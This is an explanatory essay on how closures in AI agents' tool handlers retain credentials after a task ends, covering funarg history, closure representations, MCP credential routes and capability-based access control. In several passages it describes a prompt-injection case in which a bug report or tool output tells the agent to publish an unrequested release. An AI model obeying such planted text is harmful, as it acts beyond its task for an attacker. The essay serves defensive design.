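# Escaping closures and leftover permissions in AI agents' tools

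## Scope, lifetime, and how an agent's tools get their credentials

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out by calling tools. A tool might send an email, query a database or upload a new version of some software. Most such tools need a credential, which is data, such as an API key or access token, that an outside service accepts as proof of permission. People usually give an agent a credential for one particular task. If the credential still works for the agent after the task has ended, the agent has leftover access.

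Leftover permissions in an agent's tools closely resemble escaping closures, which programming language theory describes precisely. A closure is a function that keeps access to the variables of the code around it, even after that code has finished running. If one of those variables is a credential, anyone who can call the function can still use the credential. It isn't obvious how much of the leftover access in real agents this explains.

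At 10:00 an agent gets a token so that it can publish one release of a software library. It publishes version 2.4.0, and the task ends at 10:04. The token expires at 11:00. The function that used the token, `publish`, is still in the agent's tool list, so for fifty-six minutes the agent can publish further releases that nobody asked for. In Python the case looks like this:

```python
tools = {}
def start_task(token):
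    def publish(version):
        headers = {"Authorization": "Bearer " + token}
        return post(RELEASES_URL, version, headers)
    return publish
tools["publish"] = start_task(request_token())
tools["publish"]("2.4.0")
```

Line 1 creates an empty dictionary, a table that maps names to values, to serve as the tool list. Line 2 begins a function, `start_task`, with one parameter, `token`. Line 3 begins a second function, `publish`, inside the first. Python creates `publish` when it reaches this line but does not yet run the two lines of its body. Line 4 builds a header, the part of a web request that carries the credential. Line 5 sends the version to the release service with that header (`post` and `RELEASES_URL` stand for a library function and a web address from elsewhere in the program). Line 6 returns `publish` to the caller of `start_task`. The name has no parentheses after it,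 so the caller receives the function itself and can run it later.

Line 7 runs at 10:00. It requests the token, passes it to `start_task` and stores the resulting function in the dictionary under the name "publish". Line 8 runs at 10:03, fetches the function from the dictionary and calls it. No line runs at 10:04, and nothing removes `publish` from the dictionary or cancels the token.

This example assumes that the agent's token permits publishing in general, even though the agent got it to publish one release. A service could instead issue a token that works only for version 2.4.0, which would make the leftover access much less useful.

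### Scope and extent

When programmers talk about where a variable "lives", they often conflate its scope with its extent, which differ in the example. Guy Steele's *Common Lisp the Language, 2nd Edition*, a standard reference for one dialect of Lisp, defines scope as the region of program text in which code can refer to the variable, and extent as the interval of time during which code can refer to it.

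In many functions, the difference between scope and lifetime has no visible effect. Steele's first example is a function that takes a parameter `x`, copies it and finishes. Code outside the function's body cannot refer to `x`, and no code refers to it after the function finishes.

The scope of `token` is the body of `start_task`, lines 3 to 6, including the inner function. Adding `print(token)` at the bottom of the program would raise a `NameError`, because the name isn't defined there. The extent of `token` is much longer than the run of `start_task`, which starts at 10:00 and finishes in a tiny fraction of a second. The token is still available when line 8 uses it three minutes later. LispWorks' *Issues in multitasking*, part of the manual for a commercial Lisp system, gives the rule that such variables exist for as long as some piece of code refers to them. Here, `token` continues to exist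 because the dictionary refers to `publish`, which refers to `token`.

So the example contains four intervals, and they all end at different times.

| What lasts | From | Until |
|---|---|---|
| The run of `start_task` | 10:00 | 10:00, a moment later |
| The task | 10:00 | 10:04 |
| The service's acceptance of the token | 10:00 | 11:00 |
| The variable `token` inside `publish` | 10:00 | whenever nothing refers to `publish` any more |

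The first two rows have little to do with each other, although the name `start_task` can make them look like one. `token` has to outlast the run of `start_task`, because otherwise `publish` would fail at 10:03, in the middle of the work it exists for. The problem begins only at 10:04, and no event in the Python program corresponds to that time.

A language can limit an object's usefulness to one part of a program. Steele's example is the Lisp construct `with-open-file`, which opens a connection to a file and creates an object to represent the connection. The object can survive indefinitely, but the connection closes as soon as the program leaves the construct, and the object can then no longer be used to read the file. The release example has no equivalent step that makes the token unusable.

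### Environment, free variable, closure

The Python documentation has terms for what `publish` keeps. Its *Execution model* section defines a free variable as one that a block of code uses but does not define. Inside `publish`, `version` is a parameter and `headers` gets its value on line 4, so both are local. The names `token`, `post` and `RELEASES_URL` are free. To find what a free name refers to, Python looks first in `start_task`, which encloses `publish`, then in the whole file, then among the names built into the language. A binding is the link between a name and a value, and the bindings visible to a piece of code make up its environment.

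A closure is a function together with the environment in which it was defined, but Python keeps only the variables that the function uses from enclosing functions. The Python documentation's *Glossary* uses the term "closure variable" only for these, and of the three free names in `publish`, only `token` is one. The other two belong to the file as a whole and would exist anyway. If `start_task` had a second parameter that `publish` never mentioned, `publish` would not keep it. A reader can therefore tell which variables the function keeps by reading the code, without running it.

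According to Real Python's *closure*, an entry on a tutorial site, Python stores captured data in small "cell" objects, which a programmer can inspect through the function's `__closure__` attribute. Code that holds `publish` can therefore read the token, even though the name `token` is out of scope.

Each call to `start_task` also creates a new binding. If the agent gets a second release task in the afternoon, line 7 runs again with a new token and replaces the old `publish` in the dictionary with a new one. If nothing else refers to the old function, Python can discard it along with the morning's token. That cleanup would be accidental, since it depends on both tasks using the same name in the same dictionary.

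### The agent loop

In a real agent, the model's output triggers the call that someone typed on line 8. The program around the model sends it the conversation so far, along with each tool's name, what it does and what inputs it takes. The model then produces either an ordinary reply or a tool call, which is structured text containing a tool name and arguments, here "publish" and the version "2.4.0". The model doesn't run the function itself. The program looks up the name, runs the matching function with those arguments, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model produces an ordinary reply. A function that runs in response to a tool call, such as `publish`, is called a tool handler.

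The description of `publish` lists one input, the version, and doesn't mention the token. This is an advantage of capturing the token in a closure, because a model that has never received a secret cannot repeat it in a reply or paste it into a web form. But the model can still use the token by calling `publish`. Suppose that at 10:30 the user asks for a summary of recent bug reports, and one of them contains an instruction to publish version 2.4.1 at once. If the model follows that instruction and emits the call, the program finds "publish" in the dictionary and runs it without checking whether the task that put it there is over.

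A program can add such a check or ask a person first. The Model Context Protocol's specification page *Tools* (2026) recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to deny a tool call. Asking a person gives little protection if they approve the 10:30 call by reflex.

### Clients and servers in the Model Context Protocol

That specification belongs to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. The July 2026 release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) reports close to half a billion downloads a month across the main software libraries that implement the protocol. Downloads overstate the number of users, though, because automated builds fetch the same library repeatedly.

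MCP splits the work of the eight-line program between separate programs. The overview from the Model Context Protocol (2026) project describes three participants. The host is the AI application, such as a coding assistant. A server is a program that offers tools, among other things. A client is the component inside the host that maintains the connection to one server. For example, when the editor Visual Studio Code connects to one server for the error-tracking service Sentry and another for local files, it creates a client for each. Some servers run on the user's machine and exchange messages with the host through standard input and output. Remote servers communicate over HTTP and typically serve many clients at once.

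The most important messages here are `tools/list` and `tools/call`. A client sends `tools/list` to get a server's list of tools, and the host merges the lists from all its servers into one registry for the model. The client sends `tools/call` with a tool name and arguments, and the server runs the handler and returns the result.

If `publish` were an MCP tool, the server would hold the function and its captured token, while the agent's side would hold only a name and a description. A server can mark its tool list as valid for five minutes, as in the specification's example, so a client might keep offering `publish` to the model after the server has dropped it. This is harmless because the server rejects calls to tools it no longer has. Deleting `publish` only from a host's own registry is worrying because the handler and its token stay in the server. That host's model can no longer choose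 the tool, but any other client that the server admits can still call it.

### Four routes for a credential

MCP does not settle how a handler comes by its credential. There are four usual routes:

- The handler captures the credential in a variable when some outer function creates it, as `publish` captures `token`.
- The handler reads the credential from the process environment, a set of named strings that the operating system attaches to a running program as a whole.
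- The server stores the credential in session state, a record that it keeps for one client or conversation, and the handler fetches it from there on each call.
- The caller supplies the credential as an argument of the call, or alongside the arguments, and the handler uses it without storing it.

Only the first of these is a closure in the strict sense. The process environment is mostly unrelated to a function's environment, despite the shared word. According to the Python documentation, environment variables belong to the process, along with its memory and open files, and every thread in a process shares all of its resources. A token stored there is therefore available to every handler in the program, including handlers whose code never mentions it. Local MCP servers ordinarily work this way too. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) specifies that servers using standard input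 and output should take their credentials from the environment.

For remote servers, the protocol has moved towards the fourth route. The July 2026 version removed protocol-level sessions and the session identifier that was sent in a header. Where a server supports authorization over HTTP, the client must send its token with every request, and the specification describes credentials as "per-request input, not connection state". A server that needs to keep data between calls, such as a shopping basket, should return an identifier that the model passes back as an ordinary argument, and should check the caller's authorization each time it receives that identifier.

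These rules cover the token that a client presents to an MCP server. A server that publishes releases probably needs a second credential for the release service, because the protocol forbids servers from passing on the tokens they receive from clients. The rule about per-request tokens does not determine where the server keeps that second credential, and a captured variable is one obvious place.

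### Bearer tokens

The word "Bearer" on line 4 of the program names the kind of credential. Jones and Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, define a bearer token as one that any holder can use in any way that any other holder can. The holder only has to present the string, and does not have to prove possession of a secret key or show that the token was issued to it. OAuth is a widely used standard for letting one program act on a person's account without the person's password. It uses "scope" to mean the list of operations that a token permits, which is unrelated to regions of program text.

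So the release service receives the same string at 10:30 as it did at 10:03. It can check that the token is genuine, has not expired and covers publishing, and all of this is still true. Nothing in the request indicates that the task ended at 10:04. Jones and Hardt recommend that services issue bearer tokens that last an hour or less, and the token in their sample response lasts 3,600 seconds. The token in the example also lasts an hour, so it meets that recommendation. From 11:00 the service returns an error, although `publish` is still in the dictionary and still holds the string.

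## The funarg problem: why an escaping function keeps its variables

`publish` works at 10:03 only because Python keeps the variable `token` after `start_task` has finished. Many early programming languages reused the memory that held a function's variables as soon as the function finished, so in those languages `publish` would have lost its token before anyone called it. Lisp programmers called this the funarg problem. "Funarg" is short for "functional argument", a function that a program passes around as data. A funarg is downward if the program passes it to another function as an argument. It is upward, like `publish`, if a function returns it to its caller or the program stores it for later.

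The problem arises only when the function has free variables. *The FUNARG Problem Explained* (Weizenbaum, 1968) gives the example F(X) = G, where G(Y) = X² + Y². If P = F(3), then P(4) should be 25. But F(3) has finished running by the time the system computes P(4), so the system needs some way to recover the 3.

### What happens on a stack

Most language implementations keep local variables on a stack, a region of memory that grows and shrinks at one end. Calling a function adds a frame, which holds the function's parameters and local variables. Returning from the function removes the frame. Bobrow and Wegbreit (1972), in *A Model and Stack Implementation of Multiple Environments*, call this mechanism both elegant and efficient, since hardware can implement stacks directly. The mechanism relies on the most recently called function always finishing first.

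Downward funargs respect that order. Suppose that `start_task` does not return `publish` but passes it to a helper, `retry`, which calls it repeatedly until the upload succeeds. On a stack, this happens:

1. The program calls `start_task` and adds a frame containing `token`.
2. `start_task` creates `publish`, which consists of a pointer to some code and a pointer to the frame from step 1. (A pointer is the address of a place in memory.)
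3. `start_task` calls `retry`, whose frame goes on top.
4. `retry` calls `publish`, whose frame goes on top of that. To get `token`, `publish` follows its pointer to the frame of `start_task`, two frames down.
5. `publish` returns, then `retry`, then `start_task`, and each return removes one frame.

The pointer in step 4 is always valid because `start_task` cannot finish before `retry` does. By the time the frame disappears, nothing refers to `publish` any more, unless `retry` has stored it somewhere, which makes it an upward funarg.

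In the original program, `start_task` returns `publish`. Suppose Python used a simple stack, the frame of `start_task` began at memory location 100, and each frame stored its first parameter at its start.

| Time | Event | Contents of location 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The program calls `start_task` | the token |
| 10:00 | `start_task` creates `publish`, with a pointer to location 100 | the token |
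| 10:00 | `start_task` returns `publish`, and its frame disappears | free for reuse |
| 10:03 | The program calls `publish("2.4.0")`, whose frame takes the same space | "2.4.0" |
| 10:03 | `publish` follows its pointer to get `token` | "2.4.0" |

`publish` would then send the release service a header reading "Bearer 2.4.0", which the service would reject. With a different layout, the header could contain other data from the program.

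Berry's *Block Structure* traces an Algol 68 program that goes wrong in a stranger way. An inner block creates a variable `a` with the value 0, and stores in an outer variable, `p`, a procedure that adds its argument to `a`. The call `p(3)` inside the block correctly sets `a` to 3. Then the block ends, and the program calls `p(2)`, which should set `a` to 5. On a stack, the new frame for `p` is placed exactly where the frame containing `a` used to be. Each frame links to the next frame to search for a variable, and the new frame now links to itself, so the search for `a` never ends.

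### Forbidding escape, and looking in the caller

A language can avoid the problem by forbidding upward funargs. According to Berry, Algol 60 let a program pass procedures as parameters but not assign them to variables, so a stack was sufficient. Algol 68 and PL/I allowed more kinds of assignment but usually ran on stacks too. Algol 68 stopped the dangerous cases with run-time checks, while PL/I programmers were warned about them and had to avoid them on their own. C has no nested functions, so a C function has no enclosing function whose variables it could lose. Some newer languages, covered in a later section, reject escaping functions before the program runs.

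A ban of this kind would stop the release program from returning `publish` and storing it in the tool list, but it would not necessarily prevent leftover access. An agent's tools have to be available after the code that set them up has finished, so a programmer who could not capture the token would have to put it somewhere else. The easy choice would be a global variable, which typically lasts as long as the whole program.

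Many Lisp systems took another approach, now called dynamic scoping. When a function used a free variable, the system looked for that name in the function's caller, then in the caller's caller, and so on, so no frame had to outlast its function. Weizenbaum's example of the problem with this is a function G that takes X and returns a new function of Z, which computes Z² + X. Applying G to 1 and then applying the result to 3 should give 10. But G has finished by then, so a search through the callers finds no X, and the program fails. If the program had set an unrelated X to 100 at the start, the search would find that X, and the answer would be 109.

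Under dynamic scoping, `publish` would use whatever variable named `token` its caller had, and often there would be none. If the caller had a token for a different account, the release might go out under that account. Downward funargs have the same problem, even though their frames are still on the stack. If `retry` had its own variable called `token`, the search would stop at that one. Weizenbaum argues that people who use a function should not have to know which variable names its author chose.

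Joel Moses's 1970 memo *The Function of FUNCTION in LISP*, subtitled "Why the FUNARG Problem Should be Called the Environment Problem", located the difficulty in deciding what values a function's free variables should have. "Environment problem" does seem the better name, because a function with no free variables is easy to pass around. When a function does have free variables, the hard part is choosing the environment in which to look them up. Moses also pointed out that most Lisp systems of the time were less general than the original Lisp 1.5. In Lisp 1.5, the `FUNCTION` operator packaged a function with the current environment, and the system labelled the package "FUNARG".

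### Closures and trees of environments

The remaining option is to keep the environment for as long as the function might need it. Landin's *The mechanical evaluation of expressions* (1964) describes how to do this and introduces the word "closure". Landin's closures have an environment part, which records the values of variables and the names of the function's parameters, and a control part, which holds the expression to evaluate. In one example, a function that takes r and computes k² + r² is created where k is 7. Applying it to 13 gives 49 + 169 = 218, whatever k means where the function is applied. To apply a closure, Landin's evaluator puts the caller's environment aside, switches to the closure's environment with the argument added, evaluates the expression and then restores the caller's environment. Landin remarks that closures would not need an environment part if functions could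 not have free variables.

Landin's description left some storage questions unsettled. Berry reports Clement McGowan's finding that Landin's machine evaluated some expressions incorrectly because it behaved as if it discarded variables when a function finished, even though it had the information to keep them.

Weizenbaum explains the storage most clearly, by replacing the stack with a tree. Each function call creates a small table of variables with two pointers, which a simple stack would merge into one. The first points to the table to return to when the call ends, and the second points to the table to search next for a variable that isn't in the current one. A closure contains a pointer to the table in which the program created it, and calling the closure copies that pointer into the new table as its second pointer.

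Take the function G again, and suppose that a program sets FA to G(1) and FB to G(2). There are now three tables:

```text
S0: G, FA, FB
 |-- S1: X = 1    (FA points here)
 |-- S2: X = 2    (FB points here)
```

To compute FA(3), the system creates a fourth table, S3, containing Z = 3. It finds Z in S3, follows the second pointer to S1, finds X = 1 and gets 10. The same steps for FB(3) lead to S2 and give 11. When FA(3) finishes, S3 disappears because no pointer to it remains, but S1 stays because FA still points to it. Weizenbaum's general rule is that a structure survives exactly as long as any pointer to it exists in the system.

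So removing a name from a program doesn't necessarily disable anything. In an exercise, Weizenbaum defines a function, SUCCESSOR, which adds 1 to a number, and uses it to build S8 and S9, which add 8 and 9. The program then overwrites SUCCESSOR with the number 0. S8(0) and S9(0) still return 8 and 9, because the closures have their own pointers to the original function. In the release example, overwriting `start_task` would likewise have no effect on the `publish` function it had already returned.

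### Keeping the variable or copying its value

Copying the values of the free variables into the function when the program creates it might seem simpler. McCarthy and Wooldridge proposed something close to this for Lisp. The programmer would list the variables whose values the system should fix when the function is created, and the system would look up all the others when the function is called. An explicit list is useful if some of the variables are secrets, because a reviewer can see which ones the function keeps.

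Weizenbaum objects that copying fails when a variable gets its value later. Suppose the function returned by G computes Z² + X + A, and the program assigns 10 to A only after calling G. There is no value of A to copy when G runs, so the closure has to record where A is stored and look up its value when it is called. Copying is safe in languages where captured variables never change. Java, for example, requires variables captured by its lambda expressions to be effectively constant.

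Python closures keep the variable rather than a copy of its value, so two functions from the same call can share it. Sussman and Steele (1975) give an example in *SCHEME*, where a function called SEMGEN returns a pair of functions. One adds 1 to a hidden counter, and the other subtracts 1 from the same counter when it is positive. Suppose `start_task` also created a function `renew` that fetched a fresh token every fifty minutes and assigned it to `token`. `publish` would then use each fresh token. If `renew` ran on a timer that nobody stopped, the agent could keep publishing after 11:00, and the one-hour limit on each token would no longer end the leftover access. A `publish` function that had copied the first token's value would stop working at 11:00 even if `renew` kept running.

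### From an expensive feature to the default

By the early 1970s the remaining argument was mostly about efficiency. Sandewall (1971), in *A Proposed Solution to the FUNARG Problem*, replied to Moses with examples in which Lisp 1.5's funargs were useful, and proposed a solution meant to be computationally efficient. The straightforward implementation allocates each frame on the heap, an area of memory where blocks can last for any length of time, and frees it when no pointer to it remains.

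Bobrow and Wegbreit list several drawbacks of putting every frame on the heap. Allocating and freeing blocks takes longer than moving the end of a stack. Each block has to be big enough for the maximum temporary storage its function could need, which wastes space because the functions in progress will almost never all need their maximum at once. The program also has to copy arguments from one block to another at every call, and scattering blocks in memory makes the computer fetch pages from disk more often.

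Their alternative (by the same Bobrow whose earlier solution Weizenbaum had called faulty) keeps frames on a stack but removes a frame on return only if nothing else refers to it, so a program with no upward funargs runs as it would on an ordinary stack. Each frame has one link for looking up free variables and another for returning to the caller, much like Weizenbaum's two pointers. The design also stores a frame's named variables separately from its temporary results, so two processes can share variables while continuing from different points in the code. A program can also explicitly give up its reference to an environment, which frees any frames kept only by that reference.

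In Sussman and Steele's Scheme, every function expression automatically produces a closure. They describe the language as "essentially a full-funarg LISP". In other Lisps, programmers had to mark a function when they passed it as an argument or returned it. Sussman and Steele also argue that looking up variables this way need not be slow, because the number of steps depends on how deeply functions are nested in the program text, not on how many calls are in progress. A compiler can work out a variable's position in advance.

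Python, JavaScript and most other languages used to write agents have inherited the automatic version. A programmer who writes `publish` doesn't have to specify that it should keep `token`, and may not notice that it does.

### Why keeping the variables is correct

Berry calls the two policies deletion and retention. Under deletion, a block's variables disappear when the program leaves the block. Under retention, they disappear only when no chain of pointers leads to them. To decide which was correct, Berry compared a stack-based model and a heap-based model with the copy rule, a formal definition of how blocks of code should behave. Each time the program enters a block, the copy rule gives the block's variables names with a new number, so no name is ever used twice. Berry proved that the heap-based model always produces the same results as the copy rule. The stack-based model does so only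 for restricted languages such as Algol 60, a result Berry takes from Henhapl and Jones.

However, the proof is only as persuasive as the copy rule, and a language designer who preferred deletion could write a different rule. The argument from the lambda calculus, the mathematical theory of functions from which programming languages borrowed the idea of scope, seems logically stronger to me than any argument that depends on choosing between machine models.

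Berry uses the function λx.λy.x+y, which takes x and returns a second function that takes y and adds it to x. In the lambda calculus, applying a function means replacing its parameter with the argument throughout its body, so applying this one to 3 gives λy.3+y. The 3 is now part of the returned function, and nothing that happens later can remove it.

Environments give the same answers as substitution with less copying. Sussman and Steele describe an environment as a set of "virtual substitutions", which an interpreter looks up when it needs them. An interpreter that lost x when the outer function finished would give a wrong answer, or none. Calling `start_task` with a token is equivalent to writing a new `publish` function with the token typed into its source code, at least as long as nothing reassigns the variable. The token therefore remains available to `publish` after `start_task` returns.

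This result is about what variables mean. Neither the copy rule nor the lambda calculus includes anything like a task, so the proof gives no reason to think `publish` should be able to publish at 10:30.

### What exactly a closure keeps

A language can follow the retention policy and still keep more than its functions need. Suppose that `start_task` also takes the name of the library and returns a second, harmless function:

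```python
def start_task(token, library):
    def publish(version):
        headers = {"Authorization": "Bearer " + token}
        return post(RELEASES_URL, version, headers)
    def notes_title(version):
        return "Release notes for " + library + " " + version
    return publish, notes_title
```

`publish` uses `token`, and `notes_title` uses only `library`. At 10:04 the program discards `publish` and keeps `notes_title`, because the agent still has release notes to write. Whether the token stays in memory depends on how the language represents closures.

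In Weizenbaum's design, both functions point to the table for the call to `start_task`, and a closure preserves that whole table and every table above it. Berry's heap-based model also allocates and frees all of a block's variables together. So in either system, `notes_title` keeps a token that its code never refers to.

In Python, `notes_title` has a cell only for `library`. Once nothing refers to `publish`, Python can free that function's cell for `token`, along with the token if the program has no other copy. By contrast, V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome and Node.js, has long put all the variables that any inner function captures from a scope into one shared object, and every function created in that scope points to it. A JavaScript version of `notes_title` running in V8 would therefore keep the token in memory for as long as `notes_title` existed.

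| Representation | What `notes_title` keeps | Is the token still in memory after `publish` has gone? |
|---|---|---|
| Whole table (Weizenbaum) | every variable of the call, and the tables above | yes |
| Shared object (V8) | variables that any inner function captures | yes |
| Separate cells (Python) | `library` | no, unless something else refers to it |

Compiler researchers call a closure representation "safe for space" if it doesn't make a program keep data it can no longer use. Andrew Appel and Zhong Shao developed the idea in their work on compilers for Standard ML. The simplest safe method gives each closure its own copy of just the variables it needs, but when functions nest deeply, the same variables may be copied many times. Shao and Appel's method lets closures share part of an environment when the variables in it would last equally long anyway, which avoids much of the copying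 without keeping anything extra. Their main concern was memory use. Without a safe representation, a long-running program that creates one small closure per task could accumulate a large document, or a token, for every task it had run.

Even when a function captures only the variables it uses, it can keep an agent's credential in memory. Packages for online services often provide a client object that holds a credential along with other settings. If `start_task` received such an object, and `notes_title` used `client.library` to get the library's name, Python would keep a cell for `client`, so the whole object would stay in memory, including the token. Copying the name into its own variable in `start_task`, and using only that variable in `notes_title`, would avoid this.

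Even where `notes_title` keeps the token in memory, calling it cannot publish anything. It takes a version and returns a title, and no argument makes it send the token or include it in the result. An agent whose only tool is `notes_title` has no leftover access through it. The token is still exposed to anything that can read the program's memory, such as a debugger or a crash report. Some languages also let other code inspect a closure's variables, as a later section explains.

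## Holding a reference as having a permission

Code can publish a release at 10:30 if it holds a reference to `publish`, but not if it holds only `notes_title`. Security researchers have built a general model of access control on this fact. In their object-capability model, holding a reference to an object is the same as having permission to use it. Such a reference, called a capability, names a resource and permits its holder to use that resource, and no program can forge it.

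The idea comes from operating systems. In *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations*, Dennis and Van Horn (1965) considered computers that run many people's programs at once and have to stop those programs from interfering with each other. In their design, each computation (a group of processes working on one job) has a list of capabilities, or C-list. Each entry points to an object and indicates what the computation may do with it, such as read a stretch of memory but not write to it. A program refers to a stretch of memory by its position in the computation's list, so it can't refer to memory that isn't listed.

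All the processes in a computation share one C-list, so two tool handlers in the same computation would have the same permissions. Closures can divide permissions more finely. `publish` and `notes_title` run in the same Python process but keep different variables. Miller's doctoral thesis *Robust Composition* (2006), which sets out the object-capability model in detail, treats C-lists and closures as two versions of the same thing. An object consists of code and state, and its state is a collection of references. A process's state is its memory and C-list, while a closure's state is its captured environment.

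### Handing over a procedure instead of the object

Morris (1973), in *Protection in Programming Languages*, explains that a programmer can give someone restricted access to an object by making it local to a procedure and handing over the procedure instead. Morris's smallest example is a procedure that returns the number of times it has been called. Other code can increase the count by calling the procedure but cannot reset it. This works only if other code cannot learn anything about a procedure except by running it. According to Morris, FORTRAN and ALGOL 60 enforced that restriction, and LISP did not.

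Morris wanted programmers to be able to prove that their part of a program works by reading only that part. They therefore need to know whether an object can get out of it. Morris lists three ways this can happen:

- The code passes the object to a procedure defined elsewhere.
- The code returns the object to a caller elsewhere.
- The code assigns the object to a variable that code elsewhere can use.

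In the release program, `start_task` returns `publish` to its caller, as intended. But the token also escapes, because `publish` passes it to `post` in a header. A reviewer who wants to be sure that the token goes only to the release service has to read `post` too.

The token also differs from Morris's hidden counter because it is a string, and any program that contains the same characters has the same token. Miller classes numbers and strings as data, which can be protected only by keeping it secret. A program can obtain any number it can work out, including somebody's private key. Miller reserves the word "capability" for references to things other than data, so by that definition `publish` is a capability and the token inside it is secret data.

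### Four ways to get a reference

Miller gives four ways in which an object can come to hold a reference to another object.

1. **Initial conditions.** The object already holds the reference when the analysis begins.
2. **Parenthood.** The object creates the other object, and at that moment it is the only holder.
3. **Endowment.** The object's creator already holds the reference and includes it when creating the object.
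4. **Introduction.** A third object, which holds references to both, passes one of them to the other in a message.

All four occur in the release program. The token is data, but it moves through the program as a reference would.

| Event | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The program starts | initial conditions | the main program holds `post` and `request_token` |
| Line 7 calls `start_task` with the token | introduction | the call to `start_task` holds the token |
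| Line 3 creates `publish` | parenthood | the call to `start_task` holds `publish` |
| Line 3 captures `token` | endowment | `publish` holds the token |
| Line 6 returns `publish` | introduction | the main program holds `publish` |
| Line 7 stores `publish` | introduction | the `tools` dictionary holds `publish` |

The return on line 6 counts as an introduction because Miller models a call and its return as two messages.

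In an introduction, whoever passes on a reference must also hold a reference to the recipient. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) contrasts this with ordinary keys, which their owner can copy for anyone. Miller's phrase "only connectivity begets connectivity" means that if no chain of references connects two groups of objects in the object-capability model, nothing inside either group can ever connect them.

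### Permission and authority

At 10:30, neither the person who wrote the malicious bug report nor the language model holds a reference to `publish`. But if the model follows the instruction in the report, that person has caused a release.

Miller therefore distinguishes permission, which is what a program can do directly with the references it holds, from authority, which is all the effects it can cause, including through other programs. In Miller's example, Alice can write to the file that lists a Unix system's users, but Bob can only send messages to Alice. If Alice writes whatever text Bob sends, Bob has authority to write to the file without permission. Likewise, the writer of the bug report has some authority over releases but no permission.

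Authority depends on how programs behave, so nobody can calculate it exactly in general. Miller describes two upper bounds. The topology-based bound considers only which objects hold references to which, and assumes that every program does everything its references allow. The behaviour-based bound also takes into account what some of the programs actually do. If EA is the authority that a program eventually gets, BA the behaviour-based bound and TA the topology-based bound, then

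EA ⊆ BA ⊆ TA

Both bounds are safe to rely on because an effect outside either one cannot happen, but BA raises fewer false alarms. For example, the topology-based bound on the agent's authority allows for `publish` returning its token to the caller. Anyone who reads `publish` and `post` can rule that out. A language model has no comparable code to read, so the cautious assumption is that it might call any tool in the dictionary with any arguments.

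The distinction also affects audits. Karger and Herbert proposed giving security officers a list of everyone with permission to access an object. Miller objects that such a list leaves out indirect access, even when nobody has done anything wrong. At 10:30, a list of everything in the release program that holds the token would include `publish` but not the agent that can call it.

### Making a narrower permission from a broader one

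A programmer can reduce the agent's authority by writing another function. This is called attenuation. The version below still requests a token that permits any release, but the agent gets a function that can publish only one:

```python
def start_task(token):
    def publish(version):
        headers = {"Authorization": "Bearer " + token}
        return post(RELEASES_URL, version, headers)
    def publish_2_4_0():
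        return publish("2.4.0")
    return publish_2_4_0
tools["publish_2_4_0"] = start_task(request_token())
```

The first four lines are unchanged. Lines 5 and 6 define a function that takes no parameters and calls `publish` with a fixed version. Line 7 returns only the new function, so `publish` remains as a captured variable and never enters the dictionary. Line 8 stores the new function as a tool.

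The model now has no tool that can carry out the 10:30 instruction to publish version 2.4.1. The agent could still publish 2.4.0 again, but many services would reject the duplicate, so its leftover access is much less useful. The token's scope hasn't changed, so if the string leaked through an error message, whoever found it could publish any version until 11:00.

*A Security Kernel Based on the Lambda-Calculus* (Rees, 1996) uses the same technique on a shared computer. Marge, who runs the computer, provides a procedure called `publish!` that stores an object in a common repository. Lisa wants to use only programs that Ned has checked, but she can't tell who stored each one. So Marge writes `make-publish!`, which takes a user's name and returns a version of `publish!` that adds that name to every entry. Bart gets the version that adds "Bart". He has no reference to the original, so he can't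 store a program under Ned's name.

Marge could make a separate procedure for every user because creating a closure takes almost no time or memory. The usual alternative is an access control list, which records who may use each resource. Miller and colleagues point out that these lists generally name user accounts, and that usually only an administrator can create a new account. That makes it hard to give one running function fewer permissions than another run by the same user.

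### Permission that nobody handed over

Attenuation achieves little if the code has another way to get the broad permission. Suppose the release token is also in the process environment, where every handler can read it. A handler that received only `publish_2_4_0` could then use the token to publish anything. Permission that code has because of where it runs, without receiving a reference, is called ambient authority.

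Miller and colleagues define the term more narrowly, as authority that a program exercises without selecting it. In their example, the Unix file system, a program asks to open a file by name without presenting a credential, and the request succeeds or fails according to the user account running the program. By this definition the environment variable is a borderline case, because the handler has to pick out the token and send it. A better term for it is "magic name", which Miller's thesis defines as a name in a piece of code that leads to some power the code's creator did not supply. Python's `os` module fits that description, because any code can import it and it contains the process environment.

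Two Unix commands show how much difference this makes. Both copy the contents of one file to another, and Miller and Shapiro (2003), in *Paradigm Regained*, compare them:

```text
cp foo.txt bar.txt
cat < foo.txt > bar.txt
```

The program `cp` receives two file names as strings. It must be able to open any file the user might name, so it has to run with all of the user's access to the file system. With the second command, the shell opens both files and passes the open connections to `cat`, which needs no other access to files. On an ordinary Unix system, `cat` still has the rest of the user's access. The main change under the object-capability model would be to remove that extra access.

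A tool handler that takes a file name is like `cp`, and one that receives an open file is like `cat`. Language models produce text, so tools for agents tend to take file names, as `cp` does.

### The confinement argument

Suppose an agent's developer wants to use `summarise`, a handler written by a stranger, which takes the text of a bug report and returns a summary. The developer wants to be sure the handler can't publish releases. Limiting an untrusted program in this way is called confinement. Miller compares it to buying a pocket calculator from an untrusted manufacturer. The calculator might give wrong answers, but if no wires come out of it, it can't send the buyer's financial data back. This assumes the calculator has no wireless connection. References in a program correspond to the calculator's wires.

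The argument has three premises:

1. Code cannot forge references. C++ violates this, because a C++ program can turn an ordinary number into a memory address.
2. Code cannot read a function's variables from outside. It can only call the function.
3. There is no ambient authority, so no global variable or system function gives code powers that nobody passed to it.

To publish a release, `summarise` has to call `publish` or get some other object to call it. To call `publish` directly, it needs a reference. It cannot make one up (the first premise), extract one from a function that has one (the second), or find one in a shared place (the third). It can therefore get one only through Miller's four rules. The developer gave `summarise` no such reference when creating it, and anything that `summarise` creates can start only with references that `summarise` already has. So some object that holds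 references to both `summarise` and `publish` would have to pass it the reference to `publish`. If the developer's program passes `summarise` nothing but text, this never happens. The developer can conclude this without reading the stranger's code.

The indirect route is harder to block. `summarise` returns its summary to the program around the language model, and that program holds `publish`. A summary containing an instruction to publish version 2.4.1 might lead the model to call `publish`. The argument limits only what `summarise` can do with its own references, not what a language model does after reading the result.

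Confinement also requires the user of the code to control which references the code starts with. In Miller's example, the manufacturer supplies the calculator's program and the customer supplies all its references. If the manufacturer offered calculations through a website instead, the customer could not tell what else the calculator was connected to. Remote MCP servers have the same problem, since a client cannot check which credentials their handlers hold.

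#### An objection about strings

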